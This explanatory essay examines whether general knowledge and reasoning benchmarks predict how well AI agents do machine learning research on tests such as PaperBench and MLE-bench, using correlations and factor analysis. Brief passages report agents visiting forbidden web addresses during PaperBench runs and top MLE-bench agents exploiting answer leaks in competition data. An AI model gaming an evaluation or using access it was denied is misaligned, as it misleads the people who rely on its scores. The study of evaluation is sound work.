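# Do general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks predict how well AI systems do machine learning research?

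## The two kinds of test and what it means to predict one from the other

Researchers compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many of the best-known are general benchmarks, made up of short questions on knowledge or reasoning that the model answers in text without acting on anything. In a research evaluation, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files and react to the results) spends hours on machine learning work, which may involve training models, rebuilding the experiments of a published paper or attempting something new.

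Research evaluations attract interest partly because of concern about how fast AI might advance. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), a research evaluation from OpenAI, argues that agents able to replicate and refine machine learning research could accelerate AI development, possibly faster than people can assess the risks. It proposes its test as one measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But running the test once costs thousands of dollars, while a general benchmark can cost a few dollars or less. If general scores predicted research scores well, much of that expense would be unnecessary.

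### What a general benchmark contains

GPQA Diamond is a typical test of general knowledge and reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its parent set, GPQA, as 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after more than half an hour per question with free use of the web, and people with or pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

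*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is broader and less specialised. It has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, from mathematics to law, and raises the number of options to as many as ten so that guessing would succeed less often. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions that the leading models of the time had failed before they were included. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One sample question describes a small paired bone near the tail of a hummingbird and asks only for the number of paired tendons it supports.

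Scoring is nearly as simple. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results from elsewhere, has the model reason step by step on GPQA Diamond and then looks for a final line of the form "Answer: {LETTER}". It runs the test 16 times for most models and averages the scores. The result still depends on the test settings, though these are few and easy to write down. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55%, and some older models scored well below what guessing would get because they did not format their answers properly.

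### A research evaluation from instructions to score

PaperBench needs a much longer specification. In each task, the agent must replicate from scratch the experiments in one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. It starts on a machine with one graphics processor, the paper, some clarifications from the paper's authors and a page of instructions. It can run shell commands and Python code, browse the web and read long files in pieces. It may not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero.

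The agent then works in a loop for up to 12 hours, issuing a command, receiving the output and deciding on the next command. A sensible approach would be to read the paper, choose which results to attempt first, write the code, launch training runs and debug any that crash. At the end, the agent must leave a folder of code with a script, reproduce.sh, that regenerates the results.

The graders first run the script on a fresh machine, so that numbers the agent merely typed into a file don't count as results. A second language model, the judge, then works through a rubric, a tree of requirements that the research team wrote with one of the paper's authors. Each branch of the tree ends in narrow pass-or-fail items of three sorts: whether the code implements a component correctly, whether an experiment ran, and whether its outcome matches the paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items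 in total. The score for each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch has two parts with weights 3 and 1, and the agent earns 40% on the first and 100% on the second, the branch scores (3 × 40 + 1 × 100) / 4 = 55%. The score at the root is the paper's score, and the agent's score is the mean over all papers.

The judge sometimes disagrees with human graders. Its F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, was 0.83 when compared with their grades, while random marking got 0.49. Scores also vary between attempts. With identical settings, OpenAI's o1 model scored 45%, 23% and 10% on three tries at the same paper. Averaging over 20 papers removes most of this noise, and the standard errors in the main experiment were all below one percentage point.

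A larger source of variation is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. Starace and colleagues tried two. Their basic scaffold let the model declare itself finished, which most models did far too early. The other removed that option and prompted the model to take one small step at a time. The change raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their ranking. A single general score for each model cannot match both rankings.

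The scaffold is one part of elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, scaffold and computing time to bring out a model's best performance. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast that success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would reach 54% by the start of 2026 with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. A research score therefore depends on the setup as well as the model.

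Replication from scratch is one of four families of research evaluation:

- In engineering tests, the agent builds or improves a machine learning system against a numerical target. MLE-bench uses past competitions from the website Kaggle, and RE-Bench has seven harder research-engineering tasks.
- Reproduction tests, such as CORE-Bench, supply a paper's released code, and the agent has to get the published results out of it.
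- Replication tests, such as PaperBench, withhold that code.
- In open-ended research, the agent chooses the hypothesis and the experiments itself, and nobody holds an answer key.

### The case for a substitute, and the case against

The saving would be large. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheap stand-ins for agent tests, puts the cost of one GPQA question at $0.009 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, all 198 Diamond questions cost about $1.80, and sixteen repetitions cost under $30. Starace and colleagues estimated $400 per paper for a 12-hour run of o1 and $66 for grading, which makes about $9,300 for one pass through PaperBench. These prices are for different models in different years, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Agents also need a sandboxed machine and, for machine learning work, graphics processors, whereas a general benchmark needs only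 access to the model. Song and colleagues note that these burdens lead researchers to test less often and leave rigorous agent testing mostly to well-funded groups.

It is also reasonable to expect a substitute to work. An agent replicating a paper has to understand it, follow instructions and reason about why an experiment failed, and a model that is bad at graduate-level questions will presumably struggle with all three. It is less clear that a substitute would measure the other abilities the work demands. Song and colleagues list eleven abilities and mark which tests draw on them. GPQA draws on two, instruction following and reasoning, while SWE-bench Verified draws on nine, including planning, tool use and recovery from errors. SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark, a test in which a model acts over many steps with tools. Research evaluations are also agentic, but none of the four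 agentic benchmarks that Song and colleagues studied consists of machine learning research.

Models that perform similarly on short questions can differ widely on long tasks simply because there are more steps to get right. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks (0.99 to the power 200), and an agent at 98% finishes 2%. These figures are too pessimistic for real agents, which can notice and undo mistakes, but their success then depends on that ability, which multiple-choice questions barely test.

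General benchmarks also don't test whether a system can decide what to do. Phan and colleagues excluded open-ended questions from their exam because such questions couldn't be graded automatically, and they acknowledge that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Agents in PaperBench were visibly weak at this kind of decision. They wrote reasonable plans but didn't carry them out, and none worked out how best to use the limited time. Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation). This correlation comes from one model's attempts, so we can't tell from it whether the cheaper version would rank different models correctly. Still, if leaving out execution weakens the relation that much within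 a single test, we need good evidence before using a test of chemistry knowledge to predict research performance.

Two comparisons outside machine learning research offer limited support for the same conclusion. Across ten models, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports consistently weak correlations between tests of reading long documents and performance as an agent, weakest for coding and tool use. But reading long documents is a narrower skill than general benchmarks cover. *APTBench* (2025) finds that scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, may predict little about later agent scores, but it compares raw models with versions trained further, and that training could itself change the models' ranking.

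### Ordering, estimating and forecasting

"Predict" can mean three different things here, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

General scores predict *ordering* if, among models that exist today, the model with the higher score is also the better researcher. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and *n* is the number of models. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With five models, swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical orders gives 0.9.

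*Estimating* means predicting the research score a particular model would get. A suitable measure of accuracy is the median absolute error, which is the median size of the gap between each model's predicted and true scores. Song and colleagues fit one formula to predict a model's score and a separate one to predict which of two models is stronger.

*Forecasting* asks about models that nobody has built yet.

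Ranking models by research score can be very different from estimating the scores themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose an analyst finds that research scores were about 40 points below general scores for some earlier models, and applies this rule to five new ones.

| Model | General score | Predicted research score | Actual research score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
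| B | 70 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| D | 85 | 45 | 12 | 33 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

The models are in the same order in every column of scores, so the rank correlation is 1. But the predictions have a median absolute error of 25 points, on a test where four of the five models score 12 or less. Guessing 10 for every model, without looking at the general scores, would give a median error of 5. That guess would not show which model was best, and it would miss model E by 25 points, which the median does not reflect. Fitting a curve to the actual scores would correct the estimates, but that requires running the research evaluations first.

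Suppose a sixth model has a general score of 94. The ordering suggests that it will beat E on research, but not by how much. Extending the line from D to E gives a research score of about 53, while using the average slope from A to E gives 39. Both estimates are consistent with the same data, and the general score is only six points below its maximum of 100.

### The release date as a rival predictor

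A general benchmark also has to predict research performance better than a model's release date does. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, because developers train them with more computing power and better methods. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. If models A to E came out in alphabetical order, their release dates would also reach a rank correlation of 1.

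Published correlations can look impressive for this reason alone. Epoch AI warns in its analysis of benchmark correlations that models far apart in time "will rank similarly on almost any benchmark". Its example is the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Those results range from a 2019 model to a 2025 one.

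The best test of whether the general score orders models correctly is therefore to compare models released within a few months of each other, although correlations among models of similar strength are lower for purely statistical reasons. When the general score is used to estimate a research score, its errors should be smaller than those from a trend line of past research scores against release date. Forecasting is harder because the general score of an unbuilt model is also unknown. Pimpale and colleagues tested methods that predict a benchmark score directly from release date or computing power, and others that first predict an intermediate measure of general ability and then convert it to a benchmark score. For their agent forecasts, they used release date to predict a rating based on human judgements of models' answers, then used that rating to predict the agent's score. These forecasts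 still depend on release date, so the intermediate step is useful only if agent performance follows general ability more steadily than it follows release date.

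## How closely scores on different benchmarks move together

Pimpale and colleagues used general ability as an intermediate step in predicting agent scores, which makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. This is broadly true, as Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in its database and found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs.

Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, so Epoch kept a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it ranked the shared models on both tests and computed Spearman's correlation. Ranks suit the purpose because scores flatten out as models approach the maximum, which bends the relation between one test and another. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a leftover category. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the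 same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so crossing from one subject to another costs surprisingly little. (One passage of the write-up swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms this order.)

With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.9 or more by luck one time in 24. Averaging over all 105 pairs evens out much of this luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of release dates. Epoch AI says that the high correlations of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, come partly from the long period it covers, as do those of METR's time horizon. By contrast, Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. The most useful figure here would be an average for models released close together, but Epoch AI doesn't give one. It also has no category for machine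 learning research.

Epoch combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index because their scores tend to move together. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because Epoch computes it from those same benchmarks. Even with this overlap, the lowest correlation is only 0.46.

### The general factor

More than a century ago, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, one underlying number per person that accounts for most of the differences in scores. Researchers now use factor analysis to look for a general factor in language models.

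Suppose each model has a general ability *g*, and its score on a test is λ*g* plus a part specific to that test. Both *g* and the scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The number λ, called the test's loading, measures how strongly the score depends on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72 between the first and second, 0.63 between the first and third, and 0.56 between the second and third.

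Factor analysis reverses this calculation, working out the loadings from the three correlations. The square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, and the other two are calculated the same way. Each squared loading is the share of that test's variance that comes from *g*. The shares here are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, so *g* explains about 65% of the variance on average.

With more tests, there are many more correlations than loadings, and no set of loadings will match them all exactly. The analyst can then check how large the mismatch is and whether a second factor reduces it. To guard against spurious factors, analysts often run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only factors larger than the random ones. Forecasters also condense benchmark scores with principal component analysis, a similar method that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Unlike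 factor analysis, it doesn't separate out the part specific to each test.

### One factor or several

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, after removing apparent near-copies from an initial 3,862. Scores on their 12 tests, which covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning, had an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% typical of human test scores.

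However, nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU and so shared a format and a source. A statistical model with only a general factor also fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit by adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and by letting three pairs of tests correlate more strongly than the factors implied.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was lower, at 0.56, and the statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A change in training can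 apparently raise one ability while lowering another, which matters for any attempt to use a single number to measure ability.

Later analyses differ on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) both find one dominant factor, while *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study that finds eight.

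| Source | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, explaining 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | First principal component explains 90% |
| Study cited in *One Capability or Many?* | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |

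The percentages are not directly comparable. Among the studies with one dominant factor, its share is highest in those with the fewest tests, partly because the minimum possible share is higher with fewer tests. Even if the tests are unrelated, the first principal component must explain at least 20% of the variance for five tests, but only about 2% for 44. The results also depend on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. For example, the five tests behind the 90% figure in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* don't include MMLU-Pro, whose correlation with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was only 0.04. However, some correlations in that analysis are based on as few as five models.

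It is also unclear what the general factor represents. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks from a reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, and it tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task score from model size. After subtracting these predictions, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, much as release date does, but a fair amount remains without it. The part explained by size can't help an analyst choose between two models of the same size.

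### What is left over for agentic work

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ apart from general capability. It uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in each missing score with the average from the five most similar models. The first principal component explains about half the variance. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight in it (0.30) and SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23, so scores on question answering and agentic coding largely rise together.

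The second component has its largest positive weights on agentic benchmarks, including The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and OSWorld, in which the model operates a computer. It has negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which explains the name "Claudiness".

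This bears on agentic work, because two models with equal general capability could differ systematically as agents. The component measures how far a model departs from what its general capability implies, so a model with high general capability can score low on it and still be a better agent than most others. GPT-5's place at the bottom therefore doesn't mean it is a weak agent. The evidence is also thin, because the component was barely larger than one would expect from random data, and some of the scores were estimates.

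The essay offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark data would look nearly the same in both worlds. The essay treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models are not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

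If GPQA scores and research ability rise together only because developers work on both, a change in developers' priorities could end the relation without warning. A rising GPQA score would then no longer indicate better research ability.

### A study that finds almost no relation

The comparison in *APTBench* seems to contradict all this. It compares models' scores on five general benchmarks (MMLU, BBH, EvalPlus, GSM8K and MATH) with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (which tests work at the command line) and two simulations of customer service. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models that scored above 92 on GSM8K.

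The comparison covers 12 models, most from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2 and three versions of Qwen3. None is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The scores come from developers' own publications, which don't report every benchmark for every model, so some correlations use fewer than 12 models. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores fall between 80 and 90, while those on SWE-bench Verified range from about 20 to over 60.

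Comparing only models of similar strength lowers correlations even when the underlying relation is unchanged, an effect called range restriction. Suppose a general benchmark and a research evaluation correlate at 0.90 across all models, and both scores have a standard deviation of 1. The research score is then 0.90 times the general score plus an unrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.90²) = 0.436. If we keep only models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of the general score falls to 0.30, the standard deviation of the predictable part of the research score falls to 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, but that of the remainder is still 0.436. The research score's total standard deviation is √(0.27² + 0.436²) = 0.513, and the correlation is 0.27 / 0.513, or about 0.53.

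If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the fraction of the spread that remains, the new correlation is *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). If the scores follow a bell curve, the model with the higher general benchmark score would be the better of two randomly chosen models 86% of the time in the full group and 68% of the time in the narrow one. If the original correlation were 0.73, Epoch's average, it would fall to about 0.31 in the narrow group, and the higher-scoring model would be the better one 60% of the time.

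Limiting the comparison to similar models (range restriction) weakens the general benchmark's ability to rank models by research score more than its ability to estimate those scores. The benchmark's typical prediction error is 0.436 in both groups, because the part of the research score it doesn't explain varies by the same amount. But its advantage over guessing the group average is much smaller among similar models, where guessing has a typical error of 0.513, compared with 1 across all models.

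Chance can turn a positive correlation negative, though range restriction alone can't. If the true correlation among these models were 0.3, a sample of 12 would give a negative correlation about one time in six, and a smaller sample would do so more often. The 20 correlations in *APTBench* also come from the same dozen models, so the fact that most are negative is much weaker evidence than it would be if they came from 20 separate samples.

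The remaining possible explanation is that the general tests were run on base models and the agentic tests on the finished versions. If a developer trained its model heavily for agentic work, the model would rise in the agentic ranking without moving in the general one.

But *APTBench* also contains evidence that this mismatch isn't the whole explanation. It mainly introduces a set of short questions, taken from records of agents at work, that a raw model can answer. One type shows the first steps of a bug fix and asks for the best next step. Raw models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the questions use material from SWE-bench itself, which presumably helps, but the questions about web research also gave a strong correlation. Final training evidently preserves enough of the models' ranking for some tests of the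 raw models to predict it.

The design therefore explains much of the conflict, though probably not all of it. The agent-based questions may have worked better because their content was closer to the target, or because they were harder and spread the models' scores out more. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, and it used fewer models than the one with general benchmarks. It is also weak evidence about GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which were not among the five general benchmarks.

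### Ceilings and floors

General benchmarks also distinguish less well between models as scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's Epoch Capabilities Index to its expected score on that benchmark. On such a curve, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% raises another's from 95% to only 98%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the increase from 95% to 98% would be about six more correct answers. If two models this far apart both scored in the middle of the range on a research evaluation, the gap between them could be more than 20 points.

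Many tests are already near this point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus consistently score above 85 to 90% on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, and stronger models have appeared since. *One Capability or Many?* cites a finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks, more often the older ones, are saturated, with leading models scoring too close to the top to be told apart. Wrong answer keys also lower the highest score a model can realistically get. One check of MMLU found errors in about 6.5% of questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would lose marks on most of the faulty ones.

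Scores near chance have a similar effect. The lowest correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same MMLU subtest, elementary mathematics. Average scores on the two sets were 33% and 31%, and guessing among four options yields 25%. Many models must have been guessing much of the time, which weakens the correlation even between tests of nearly the same thing.

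A low correlation among frontier models can have several causes. The models may score near the maximum on the general benchmark, the research evaluation may be so hard that most of them score near the minimum, or the two may require different abilities. Harder general questions would help with only the first problem.

### Whether knowledge and reasoning tests add to each other

If tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning measured different abilities, combining them might predict research performance better than either alone. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for such a difference within MMLU. They took the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 questions and used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated one ability for each model in science,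 technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another in the remaining subjects, on the working assumption that STEM questions require more reasoning and the rest more recall.

They conclude that MMLU mixes "fundamentally separable constructs" and mainly measures the retrieval of facts. Two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one, so the difference between them is probably real, but it is small. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, and for 83.5% of models they differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions included models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which was much stronger in STEM.

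Paquin and Jain found that 11 of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores (22%) were not among the top 50 in STEM. But STEM makes up less than a quarter of MMLU, and a ranking based on fewer questions will differ somewhat by chance. When Paquin and Jain ranked the models on random sets of the same number of questions, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out, and when they used random groups of whole subjects, 22.4% did. They do not treat the 22% as independent evidence of separate abilities.

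The models in this audit range from 3.2 million parameters to over 180 billion, which raises the correlation. But even if the spread of ability were only 30% as wide, the correlation would fall only from 0.965 to about 0.74, so a separate STEM score would probably add little to an overall MMLU score. This may understate the difference between knowledge and reasoning in general, because the division by subject is crude: STEM includes college biology, which involves a lot of recall, but excludes formal logic. Step-by-step reasoning also helps much more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, where it sometimes lowers scores.

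Adding a test closer to the target work may be more useful than adding a second general one. *One Capability or Many?* used ten models to compare how well generic benchmarks and benchmarks built around particular occupations predict scores on GDPval, a test of professional work. The occupational benchmarks matched or beat the generic ones in most comparisons.

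## Model rankings on engineering and replication tasks

Comparing the same models' scores on both kinds of test is a more direct way to check whether general scores rank models by research ability. Few published tables include both, so most of the comparisons below combine separate sources. The rank correlations are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the sources.

### PaperBench in 2025

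In early 2025, Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each PaperBench paper, using their basic scaffold. The table rounds the GPQA Diamond scores that developers announced for these models at or near launch, because the figures for one model can vary by a point or two between versions and publications.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Rank | PaperBench (%) | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
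| o3-mini | 80 | 1 | 2.6 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| o1 | 78 | 2 | 13.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 4 | 21.0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62 | 5 | 3.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 6 | 4.1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 38. With six models, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 38) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 228/210, or −0.09, so GPQA Diamond did not predict the PaperBench ranking for these models.

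o3-mini accounts for most of the disagreement between the two rankings, contributing 25 of the 38 points in the sum of squared rank differences. Without it, the rank correlation among the other five models is 0.60. Starace and colleagues read the logs and found that o3-mini often had trouble using its tools, a skill that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked fourth on GPQA and first on PaperBench, was the only model that didn't frequently stop early.

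Starace and colleagues also tested three of the models with a second scaffold, which prevented early stopping, and o3-mini's PaperBench score rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. On GPQA, the three models rank o3-mini, o1, Claude, from highest to lowest. Their PaperBench order under the basic scaffold is the reverse, a rank correlation of −1. Under the second scaffold, the order is o1, Claude, o3-mini, and the rank correlation with GPQA is −0.5.

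Using each model's better score from the two scaffolds changes the results more. The order becomes o1, Claude, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini, and the correlation with GPQA over all six models rises from −0.09 in the main experiment to 0.66. This isn't a fair ranking, since three of the models were tested with only one scaffold. But it shows that the choice of scores determines whether GPQA appears to predict replication fairly well or not at all.

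GPQA was also misleading about how o1 compared with human experts. o1 scored 78% on GPQA, well above the 65% that experts scored on questions in their own fields, but on PaperBench it scored well below people with comparable training. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning, collected three attempts at each of four papers, and extended the best attempt on each. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of human work, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

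o1 was ahead in the first hours, when the people were presumably still reading the paper, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour and the people later overtook it. Tripling o1's time limit to 36 hours raised its average over the full benchmark only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Agents' reproduction scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of a permitted 12 hours, which suggests that few contained experiments on the scale of the original papers.

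### How little a few models can establish

A correlation computed from six models is a very rough estimate. The usual method for putting an interval around it, developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts the correlation *r* into *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)). The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times that error, then converting back, gives a 95% interval for the correlation.

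Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.80 between a general benchmark and a research benchmark across eight models. Fisher's *z* is then 1.099, with a standard error of 1/√5 = 0.447. This gives a 95% interval of 0.222 to 1.975 for *z*, or 0.22 to 0.96 for the correlation. The general benchmark could be anything from nearly useless for choosing between models to an excellent substitute for the research benchmark. With 30 models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.62 to 0.90.

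For PaperBench, the interval around the correlation of −0.09 runs from −0.84 to 0.78, so the result is compatible with both Epoch AI's average of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and a strong negative correlation. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the GPQA scores. The correlation would be 0.14 if o1 and o3-mini, which are two points apart, swapped places on GPQA, and −0.31 if Claude and Gemini did.

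Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow. Fisher's method is meant for ordinary correlations and slightly understates the error for rank correlations. It also assumes the models are independent, but three of the six came from OpenAI and probably share strengths and weaknesses.

### MLE-bench and Kaggle competitions

Engineering tests have a longer record than replication tests. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, turned past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. On Kaggle, teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, excluded those organised by users, which are less carefully vetted, and picked 75 of the remaining 586 by hand. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 in under two hours, not counting training time, and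 that 15 would take more than ten hours.

The agent receives the competition's description and data and has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It has to train a model and write that model's predictions for the test cases into a file. It can't fill in the predictions from its own knowledge or look up solutions online. It can use a tool to check whether the file has the right format, but not how good the predictions are.

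The grader then scores the file by the competition's measure and looks up where that score would have placed on the final human leaderboard. An agent earns a bronze medal for finishing in the top 40% of a field of fewer than 250 teams, in the top 100 of a field of 250 to 999, or in the top 10% of a larger one. The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal, so in a field of 1,000 teams, 100th place counts the same as first, and 101st earns nothing. This makes MLE-bench stricter than PaperBench, which gives credit for partial work.

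Chan and colleagues ran four models with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions.

| Model | Valid submission (%) | Any medal (%) | Medals per valid submission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8 | 16.9 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 54.9 | 8.7 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 51.1 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3 | 3.0 | 11 |

The developers' GPQA scores also put o1-preview first and Llama last, but they put Claude ahead of GPT-4o. With that one swap, the rank correlation is 0.80. The swap may be noise, because the engineering scores of GPT-4o and Claude differ by 1.1 points, with standard errors of 0.5 and 1.8. The agreement is strong, but with only four models, a random order would agree at least this well one time in six.

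o1-preview won more than five times as many medals as Llama, but less than twice as many per valid submission (last column), which suggests that much of its lead came from submitting usable files more often. The agents had a tool for catching invalid files, and their instructions encouraged them to use it, but they often didn't. General benchmarks barely test this kind of diligence, though in this small group the models with higher GPQA scores mostly showed more of it.

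The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. If an agent wins a medal in *c* of *n* runs at a competition, the chance that a random selection of *k* of those runs includes at least one medal is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent with two medals in 16 runs has a 12.5% chance of a medal in one attempt and a 77% chance of at least one in eight. Averaged over all the competitions, GPT-4o scored 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one attempt. A tester with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer the weaker model if it is cheap enough.

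Scores have since risen considerably. The best entry on the public leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* in February 2026 won medals in 77.8% of attempts. The leaderboard is a poor source for ranking models, though, because nearly every team enters its own scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores range from 38.7% to 59.6% depending on the scaffold and the time allowed. Some competitions also leak their answers. In one about requests for free pizza, a username field reveals which requests succeeded. The teams behind the two highest entries acknowledged that their agents used such leaks.

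Apart from AIDE, only a scaffold called R&D-Agent appears with several models. It scored 22.4% with o1-preview, 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1 together, and 35.1% with GPT-5, which had half as much time as the others. The scores rise with the models' general ability, but just as consistently with their release dates.

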